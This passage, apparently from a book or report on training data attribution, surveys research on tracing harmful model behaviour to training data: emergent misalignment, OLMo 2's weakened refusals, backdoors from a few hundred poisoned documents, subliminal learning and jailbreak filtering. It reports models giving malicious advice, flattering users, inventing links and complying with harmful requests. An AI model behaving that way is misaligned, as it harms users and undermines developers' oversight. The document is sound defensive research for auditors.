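$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]$$

where the averages are over prompts and over the replies that the model might give to each. The auditor wants the group removal effect of a set of training data $S$ on this rate:

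$$\Delta R(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus S})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\big]$$

These averages are over training runs, so an effect of −0.05 means that training without $S$ lowers the rate by five percentage points on average. An auditor who cares only about one deployed model could hold the random choices in training fixed instead of averaging over them, as MAGIC does.

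Attributing a behavior depends on which prompts are used and what counts as harmful. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have a language model grade each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count a reply as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Without the coherence threshold, gibberish could count as misaligned.

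Small changes in the rate of harmful replies can matter a lot. If a model writes ten million replies a day and the harmful share rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it writes 1,000 more harmful replies every day. A test of 440 replies would probably miss the increase, since it would find no harmful replies 96% of the time at the lower rate and 92% at the higher one. The auditor would need about 120,000 replies from each model for the measured difference to be about twice its standard error.

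The influence function could estimate this effect without retraining, but it requires the gradient of the behavior measure. $R$ has no ready-made gradient because $h$ is an outside judge's verdict on words sampled from the model. The usual workaround is to use the loss on one harmful reply as the behavior measure, or query, but this estimates the effect on that reply instead of on $R$.

### Why one reply is a poor query

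As with the school science questions, the loss on a whole reply mostly reflects its wording, and most words in a harmful reply depend more on its topic, grammar and format than on the harm. Training examples that share the reply's vocabulary can therefore score higher than examples that made the model harmful.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, asked a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions how to get revenge. It recommended buying a weapon and made remarks about identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. They then grouped the training data by topic and looked for the most influential groups. An ordinary influence function put legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences near the top. Their own method, which uses a different query, found groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

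Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on properties they could remove from the training data. They trained small language models with and without sentences containing a certain grammatical construction, kept the test sentences that only the model with the full data got right, and checked whether the most influential training sentences contained the construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", querying with the correct sentence alone was not enough. They had to subtract each training sentence's influence on a wrong version, "The boy hurt herself", which cancels most of what the two versions have in common. The same was true of words like "anymore" that normally need a negative. The subtraction made much less difference for two other constructions and for facts about the world.

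Even with the subtraction, at most 30% of the top ten sentences for reflexives contained a reflexive, compared with up to 86% for constructions like "There are few cars". Many of the sentences without a reflexive were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee", and may well have helped the model learn the rule, but the researchers did not test this by retraining without the top-ranked sentences. They note earlier evidence that influence functions find more abstract similarities in larger models, so similar wording may be less of a problem there.

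### Emergent misalignment

Similar wording does little to help find the training data that caused a harmful behavior when the data and the behavior concern different subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others. Vetter and colleagues credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and found that it recommended enslaving humans and gave malicious advice about matters unrelated to programming. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice can have the same effect.

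One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during their original training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature that became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. Vetter and colleagues artificially strengthened a similar feature in Gemma 3 27B, which made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

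*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also raises the possibility that some of the misbehavior comes from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on correct versions of the same data doesn't produce comparable misalignment. But its possible role is a reason for an auditor to compare the effect of removing the suspicious data with the effect of removing the same amount of data at random.

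### Weighting many replies by their scores

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, build a query from hundreds of replies. They sample ten replies to each prompt and have a language model score each from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They then subtract the prompt's average score and use the result as a weight on the reply's gradient:

$$g=\sum_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\big(s_{xj}-\bar{s}_x\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_{xj}\mid x)$$

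Here $s_{xj}$ is the score of the $j$-th reply to prompt $x$, and $\bar{s}_x$ is the average for that prompt.

Suppose three replies to a prompt score 8, 8 and 2. Subtracting the average of 6 gives weights of +2, +2 and −4. Because the weights add up to zero, whatever the three gradients share because the replies are all in English cancels, while what sets the bad reply apart remains. Comparing "himself" with "herself" uses the same idea, but here the auditor doesn't have to write matched pairs.

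The query also comes close to the auditor's estimand. For any scoring rule $s$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_y[s(y)]=\mathbb{E}_y\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

so weighting gradients by scores estimates how the average score responds to a change in the parameters, even though the judge is not part of the model. Subtracting the average reduces the noise and changes the expected result only by a constant factor. If the score were simply 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, $g$ would estimate the gradient of the rate $R$, again up to a constant factor.

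Paulo and colleagues compare $g$ with each training example's gradient, with or without the EK-FAC correction for curvature. They use only the angle between the two gradients, not their lengths, so the scores rank the examples but don't predict how far the rate would fall.

The method works only if some of the sampled replies are harmful. If a model gives one harmful reply in 10,000, ten replies to each of 44 prompts will probably include none, and $g$ will reflect only differences among acceptable replies. The auditor would first have to find prompts that provoke the behavior.

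A simpler aggregate query uses only harmful replies. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored each training example by its average gradient similarity to a set of replies that a judge had confirmed as harmful. They tested this on models fine-tuned with 6,000 examples of insecure code, adding 6,000 matching examples of secure code to the set being scored. The scores separated the insecure examples from the secure ones with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. Before the insecure-code fine-tuning, the AUROCs were 0.431 and 0.552, close to chance, so an auditor would need the misaligned model itself. Part of the difference between the results before and after fine-tuning may arise because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones.

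### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues tested their scores by retraining. They used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 examples from each. In most experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model that gave aligned replies more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning.

Their 44 test prompts had little to do with careers. Some were about the model's opinions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Others were about everyday troubles or emergencies, such as a pan of burning oil. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of 440 replies, and the researchers counted replies scoring below 3 as misaligned. They trained 12 models for each condition, one for each combination of four sets of random starting values and three orders of the data.

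The table gives approximate results for the career advice. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and replies, labeled all the bad advice unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by how strongly it rated them unsafe.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Chosen at random | Little change |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
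| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Each condition was measured on 5,280 replies, so random word choice adds an error of only about 0.7 percentage points. Differences between training runs add to this error, but the gap between removing the most and the least influential examples is large, at nearly 15 points. The gap also appeared in the other two datasets. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant made almost no difference.

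The query was built from the same prompts used in the test, which could have made the method look better than it is. But a query built from only 22 of the 44 prompts worked about as well on the full test. Queries built from one type of prompt also worked about as well on the other types, though they did slightly better on their own type. This is encouraging for an auditor, who can't test every prompt that users will write.

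Still, the reduction was modest. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples left 40% of the replies misaligned. As with the planted trigger, the remaining examples were enough to teach the behavior, so it didn't come from a few bad ones that could be deleted.

### An almost perfect classifier can be the worse filter

In another test, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal parts good and bad career advice. WildGuard separated the two with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing the 20% that WildGuard ranked highest.

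AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one, so it doesn't depend on how the bad examples are ordered among themselves. Out of every 100 examples in the mixture, 50 are bad and each filter removes 20. All of the examples WildGuard removed were bad, compared with about 96% of those EK-FAC removed, so WildGuard left 30 bad examples and EK-FAC left about 31. The result then depends on which bad examples remain, and EK-FAC had removed the ones with more effect on the model.

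The advantage was small and depends on how much data the developer is willing to remove. If the developer removed half the data, WildGuard could catch nearly all the bad advice, and a method with a lower AUROC would leave more of it. A classifier works better when the harmful data are easy to recognize and the developer can discard all of them. Attribution is more useful when every example is bad, or when harmful effects come from data that look harmless. Reddy and colleagues found a larger difference on a public fine-tuning dataset. Attacks on a Qwen model succeeded 37% of the time after gradient filtering. After filtering by a language model judge, they succeeded 47% of the time, about as often as with no filtering.

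Paulo and colleagues could not say exactly what made an example influential. The most influential examples were more often overconfident and plainly wrong. One told a person returning to work to explain the employment gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-ranked example recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But ranking the examples by a language model's ratings of qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence changed the misalignment rate less than ranking them by influence did.

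### Low influence does not mean harmless

Removing the least influential examples raised the misalignment rate in the table, but those examples were still harmful, just less so than the rest. When Paulo and colleagues trained models only on small selections of the bad advice, a 5% selection of low-scoring examples produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, several times that of the original model. Another 5% selection produced up to 60%.

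So the same examples can raise the misalignment rate when they are the only fine-tuning data and lower it when they accompany worse advice. Perhaps the milder advice dilutes the effect of the worse advice. Training on a random 5% of the data also gave slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. As with P and Q, an example's effect depends on the rest of the training set, so an influence score applies only to the dataset the auditor started with. A developer who moved the low-scoring examples into a clean dataset could make a model trained on that dataset more misaligned.

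The ranking was informative across its whole range. The researchers divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each. The rate was about 20 points lower for the least influential tenth than for a random tenth, about 20 points higher for the most influential, and rose fairly steadily in between. Some of this variation reflects how well the models learned to give bad advice at all. Training on the least influential fifth reduced bad advice about careers from about 95% of replies to slightly below 80%.

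### Using scores from another model

An outside auditor may be unable to calculate gradients on the model under investigation and may have to use another model instead. Paulo and colleagues compared scores from several sizes of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. For the same model trained with different random seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the automotive advice dataset and sometimes negative for the other two datasets.

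The retraining results were more favorable. Scores from other models still separated OLMo's more influential examples from its less influential ones, but the gap in misalignment was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Using a model from the same family did not guarantee a better match. When the researchers filtered data for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 using scores from the 14-billion-parameter version, they recovered only half the gap.

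Reddy and colleagues had mixed results when they switched the source of the harmful replies. With gradients from the Mistral model, replacing Mistral's harmful replies with Qwen's lowered the AUROC only from 0.865 to 0.832. With gradients from the Qwen model, using Mistral's replies lowered it from 0.604 to 0.247, far below chance, so secure examples usually ranked above insecure ones. An auditor working from a substitute model should therefore check the ranking by retraining at least once.

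### Using a direction inside the model

Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on a reply with a measurement inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A trait such as malice often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations on ordinary replies from the average on malicious ones. If $v$ is the direction and $a_\theta(x)$ the activations on a text $x$, the behavior measure is

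$$B(x;\theta)=v^\top a_\theta(x)$$

The researchers put this $B$ into the influence function formula and call the result Concept Influence. It estimates how much each training example strengthens the trait on $x$. The wording of $x$ has less effect on the ranking, because parameter changes that affect only topic or grammar mostly leave activity along $v$ unchanged. For $x$, they used the replies that a judge found most malicious.

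Training could slightly increase activity along a direction in every reply without making any reply harmful, so this activity doesn't measure how often replies are harmful. It is useful to an auditor only if removing the top-ranked data also changes what the model writes, and checking this again requires retraining.

### Faster approximations

Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues show how to simplify it in steps. Leaving out the Hessian and the terms that connect the parameters to the activations reduces the score to how strongly an example's loss pushes the activations along $v$. One can approximate that push by comparing the training reply $y$ with the reply $y'$ that the model would have written to the same prompt:

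$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

This is projection difference, a method from earlier work on persona vectors. Leaving out $y'$ as well gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(x,y)$. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples. The first two figures exclude the time spent calculating the inverse Hessian.

| Method | What it measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the loss of harmful replies | 1,161 |
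| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the trait's direction | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | How much more of the trait the example has than the model's own reply | 142 |
| Vector filter | How much of the trait the example has | 57 |

The two fast methods can run on the original model, so a developer can screen data before training. But the vector filter gives a high score to any text that shows the trait, even if the model would already have written the same thing and so has little to learn from it. Both methods can also miss an example that causes the trait without showing it. In the researchers' tests, they became unreliable on a set of math problems with wrong answers, which don't look evil, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

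The opposite error is also possible, because a text can show a trait without teaching it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. They then fine-tuned models on cleaned-up versions of these human-written texts, paired with suitable prompts. In Gemma 3 27B, this made at most 4.6% of replies misaligned, and about a third of the replies were incoherent when the rate was that high. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, training on them made up to 10.4% of replies misaligned, with far less incoherence. With the same training settings, questions and answers based on random documents led to 4.0% misaligned replies. The content of the documents therefore mattered, but so did its form, and a filter based only on the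 trait would have treated the original documents as the cause.

### Retraining with Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken math, each mixed with an equal amount of good data. A judge scored the retrained models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

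Removing the highest-scoring data lowered the trait scores, and training on only that data usually raised them. Kowal and colleagues report that, for insecure code, Qwen's average evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on a selected subset. Such an average could come from a few extremely malicious replies or many mildly unpleasant ones, so an auditor would also want to know how many replies crossed a threshold.

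In Qwen, Concept Influence beat the ordinary influence function on all four datasets for both the evil trait and sycophancy. For sycophancy, however, projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets. The vector filter worked well for Llama, although insecure code did not make Llama misaligned. The ordinary influence function used only malicious replies as its query, so these results don't show whether Concept Influence would also beat the centered scores of Paulo and colleagues, which contrast good replies with bad ones.

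The methods also ranked the data differently. Rankings that used the trait's direction tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the ordinary influence function's ranking. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and found a similar divide. Methods agreed moderately on their rankings when they used the same kind of information, such as gradients or activations, and little otherwise.

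Kowal and colleagues also tried OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training a Qwen2 base model on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, the simplest method, did best here, probably because the harmful conversations resembled the harmful replies that the researchers wanted to prevent. Concept Influence did slightly worse than the ordinary influence function on very small selections, though within the margin of error, and better once the selection exceeded 10% of the data.

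All of these queries require the auditor to know which behavior to look for. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training, identified the new features without using knowledge of the trigger, and ranked the data by influence on those features. The ranking separated examples with the trigger from those without it with an AUPRC of 0.946, where chance was 0.5 because half the examples contained the trigger. An auditor would need access to the model from before the training and to the suspicious data, and real triggers would probably appear in far fewer than half the examples.

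## Can harmful behavior in a released model be traced to the data that caused it?

Harmful behavior can sometimes be traced to the data that caused it, if the training data and an earlier version of the model are available. The clearest case so far is OLMo 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its maker, the nonprofit Ai2, releases the training data and saved versions of its models, so outsiders can change one stage of training, rerun it and compare the result with the official model. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

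### How preference training weakened refusals

OLMo 2 first learned to predict text, then learned from example replies, and then went through preference training. Each item in the preference data has a prompt $x$, an accepted reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. The training method, direct preference optimization, lowers the loss

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

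Here $p_0$ is the model before preference training, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the accepted reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It includes no information about why one reply was better.

Before this stage, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests with or without a formatting instruction. Afterward, it often complied when the request included one. For example, it wrote false information about a competitor in 95% of replies when the request ended with "no more than 50 words", and in none when it didn't. Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern across 120 prompts from real users, and a stronger version in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

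The way Ai2 built the preference data suggests an explanation. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted reply, and the rejected reply was picked at random from the rest. If GPT-4o gave credit for following instructions, a harmful reply that kept to the word limit could have outscored a polite refusal.

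### Matching the change in behavior to the data

Xiao and Aranguri looked for preference pairs in which the accepted and rejected replies differed in the same way as the model's replies after and before preference training. They did this in four steps:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled replies from both versions of the model, with and without formatting instructions. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful replies only from the later version and only with the instructions.
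2. For each of these requests, they ran both versions' replies through the earlier model and averaged the activations over each reply. Subtracting the earlier version's average from the later version's gave a behavior difference vector. They averaged the 150 vectors into a single vector, $v$, which they call a probe.
3. For each preference pair $i$, they subtracted the average activations on the rejected reply from those on the accepted reply. This gave a datapoint difference vector, $d_i$.
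4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$s_i=\frac{v^\top d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Suppose the activations were two numbers, one that rises with compliance and one that rises with length, and that $v=(3,1)$. A pair whose accepted reply complies and whose rejected reply refuses might have $d=(2,0)$, which gives a score of 0.95. Reversing the labels changes the score to −0.95. A pair that differs only in length, with $d=(0,2)$, scores 0.32.

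In the real data, the scores ran from −0.63 to 0.59. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs were the other way around, so the dataset contained training examples that favored compliance and others that favored refusal.

Adding $v$ to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests that had formatting instructions, but hardly affected its replies to the same requests without those instructions. This is good evidence that $v$ captures the behavior. The scores still measure only resemblance, as in the earlier work on persona vectors that this method extends, so measuring the effect of the data requires retraining.

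### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping sources

Xiao and Aranguri edited the 378,000 preference pairs in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful replies | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse at math |
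| Drop all pairs with a reply from any of four models | 84% | No significant change in math |

Swapping the labels of pairs probably works better than removing them for the same reason relabeling did in logistic regression. At the start of preference training, $p_\theta=p_0$ and $m=0$, so swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient. This changes the gradient twice as much as removing the pair does.

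The researchers compared the probe with a gradient-based method called LESS and with a language model judge that ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted reply was. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better for the smallest removals. A developer who wants to remove very little data might therefore choose one of the alternatives.

Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which required a language model to grade about 3.2 million replies. The judge graded about 756,000 replies for $500, so at the same price per reply, building the probe would have added about $2,100. The probe is cheapest for an auditor who already has examples of the behavior or will use it on many datasets.

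The most effective change removed data by source instead of by individual pair. For each of the 20 models, the researchers calculated what share of its accepted replies appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair containing a reply from any of the four models with the highest shares.

This comparison favors the source-level change, because it probably removed far more data. If the 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of pairs, or roughly 139,000, would include at least one of the four. The researchers also tried four ways of ranking the models. Each picked a different four, and the 84% comes from the best set. Dropping four models at random would show how much of the improvement came from the choice of models.

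Even so, removing a source is often the counterfactual a developer most needs. It takes out similar pairs together, including ones that a ranking would miss, so fewer remain to teach the same behavior. It also matches a decision the developer can make about whose replies to use in the next dataset. The developer could also instruct the grader to prefer replies that refuse harmful requests, but the three experiments don't show how well that would work.

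### Filtering a dataset for safety in general

Xiao and Aranguri started from one known fault in one model, but in October 2026 Reddy and colleagues looked for data that weakens safety more generally. They compared the gradient of each example in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe replies from another dataset. They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples with the most similar gradients and called the remainder SafeTulu.

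To save computing power, they calculated the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used only its last four layers. Processing all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 chips. They then trained four larger models on SafeTulu and attacked them in two ways. One attack adds a string of text, optimized by a program, to a harmful request. The other approaches the harmful subject gradually over a conversation. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

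| Model | Added text: all of Tulu 3 | Added text: random 20% removed | Added text: SafeTulu | Conversation: all of Tulu 3 | Conversation: random 20% removed | Conversation: SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 43.0% | 41.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 46.0% | 43.3% |
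| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 41.7% | 43.7% | 37.7% |

SafeTulu did better than random removal every time, although more than a third of the conversational attacks still worked. Encouragingly, gradients from such a small model were also useful for models from other families.

Other abilities changed little. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5% on math word problems and from 45.1% to 45.9% on medical questions. The results for the smaller models are less informative because they did about as well as guessing on the medical questions, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

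Removing more data did not make the models even safer. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of the added-text attack fell from 38.0% to 30.3% when 20% of the data was removed, but rose to 39.0% when 40% was removed. The filter may have started removing examples that supported safety.

It is unclear which of the removed examples mattered. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant for safety training, including some plain refusals. Math solutions containing Python error messages were 1.7 times as common among the removed examples as among the rest. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive, because they did not retrain with only one kind of example removed. They measured a group removal effect for the whole 20%, which doesn't show that any one part was harmful.

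### Behaviors that survived filtering

Both of these successes concern how readily a model complies with harmful requests, which may be unusually easy to change by filtering. In an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee describe trying to remove seven behaviors from a version of OLMo 3 7B, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 examples, ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Removing the top 10% did no better than removing a random 10% for most behaviors, though refusal was a clear exception.

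Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make such phrases less common in the model's answers. Deleting every bold marker from the training examples didn't reduce bold formatting in its answers either. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, all the behaviors except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker.

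They suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant-like character, which almost any fine-tuning on assistant replies brings out. If so, removing fine-tuning data is the wrong counterfactual, and an auditor would have to look at an earlier stage of training. OLMo 3's earlier training included Tulu 3, which has many assistant replies. But their experiment was small, and their fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official model. Its habits may have been too unstable for a moderate effect to show.

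The attribution methods had some use. Rosser and Lee also trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, which produced emergent misalignment. They then removed 6,000 examples at a time and retrained.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Bad advice among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
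| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

With 800 replies per model, the difference between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. The method that compares activations removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so it mattered which bad examples remained. Removing the whole source ended the behavior. The judge did just as well because bad financial advice is easy to recognize.

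### Looking for behaviors nobody has named

A probe for a behavior needs examples of it, so someone must notice the behavior first. The researchers found OLMo 2's weakness by chance in a collection of real conversations. They also tried searching without a particular behavior in mind. They calculated a difference vector for each of many ordinary user prompts, compared these with the vectors for random preference pairs, and grouped similar ones. The groups included one for longer greetings, one for changes in formatting, and two for harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. The researchers do not claim that this search alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

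Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, search the preference data before training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, some of which match recognizable concepts. Let $u_{i,m}$ measure how much more strongly concept $m$ appears in the accepted reply of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. For a group $G$ of pairs with similar prompts, they subtract the average of this measure over all the other pairs from its average over the group:

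$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}u_{i,m}\;-\;\frac{1}{N-|G|}\sum_{i\notin G}u_{i,m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset. A large positive value predicts that training will strengthen the concept on prompts of that kind. The second term corrects for anything more common in accepted replies generally, such as length.

They tested their predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the model changed for concepts across the whole dataset, and 58% for concepts tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model much. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so predictions for other prompts could be less accurate.

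Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes some unexpected behaviors that a model picked up in training. The model gave many more links in answers about sensitive subjects, and nearly all of them were invented. It flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions, even though a general test for sycophancy showed almost no change. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters whose gas kills the fish in a pond. It had learned to do this from preference pairs in which the rejected reply politely declined.

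Few people would have thought to test for the fish, but a person still has to review the predicted changes and decide which are problems. Even after identifying the invented links and the flattery, Goodfire, which sells a product based on this work, could only partly reduce them. The method also needs a rejected reply for comparison, which ordinary fine-tuning data does not include.

### A few hundred documents acting together

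An attacker can plant a behavior that ordinary prompts never bring out. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

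The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

These results are a problem for attribution methods that score one document at a time. Since 250 documents are enough to poison a model, an auditor who removed half of a set of 500 and retrained the model would still have a poisoned one. Removing any one of the 500 would presumably change almost nothing, although Souly and colleagues did not test single documents. The set behaves like P and Q on a larger scale, and its effect shows up only when an auditor considers removing most of it. However, the documents share a trigger phrase, so an auditor who finds one can search for the rest.

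Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Measuring the rate of harmful replies would not detect this behavior unless some test prompts contained the trigger.

Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor, but the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive realistic safety training. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

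### Traits in data that look unrelated

Poisoned documents contain something odd that a reader could find, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student may then choose cats much more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

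A judge that reads the training data would find nothing wrong with it. Removing the teacher's numbers would still work, because a student that never trained on them couldn't pick up the trait from them. An auditor would therefore need a record of which model generated each example. Gradients or activations might also help, since the effect seems to depend on a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers eliminated the effect by excluding from training the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions.

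Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned openly downloadable models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, with LoRA, which trains a small set of adjustments instead of all the parameters. The effect was strongest for adjustments of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. In one test, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of replies with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt.

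This makes subliminal learning less likely to spread traits by accident, but auditors can't ignore it, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models. The effect also appeared reliably in the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them. An auditor who never tests a model with its usual system prompt could miss most of the trait.

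## What goes wrong when the answer to one question is used for another?

A correct measurement can lead to a wrong decision if someone uses it to answer a different question, and better estimates would not prevent this. For example, a training song may closely resemble a generated one without having affected it, and a document may have changed a model's answer without supporting that answer.

### Similar songs and influential songs

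AI-tribution, a music tool from 2026, shows users the training songs that sound most like a song they have generated. A user could easily mistake this for a list of the songs that caused the output, which would be a claim about what the generator would have produced without training on them.

A study of the tool involved 26 people. Such a study can show whether people understand the list or find it useful, but nobody can tell by listening what a model would have generated without training on a particular song.

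Tools like this usually rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate program calculates from each recording so that similar recordings get similar numbers. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, used them to search a music generator's training data, and their similarity rankings largely agreed with the judgments of human listeners. This agreement is good evidence that the method measures resemblance, but it isn't evidence about influence, because the listeners were judging resemblance too.

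The rankings also depend on the program that calculates the embeddings. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025) warns that similarity search relies entirely on how that program represents music. If one program responds mainly to melody and another to instruments, they will list different songs for the same output, even though the training data's effect on that output is the same whichever program is used.

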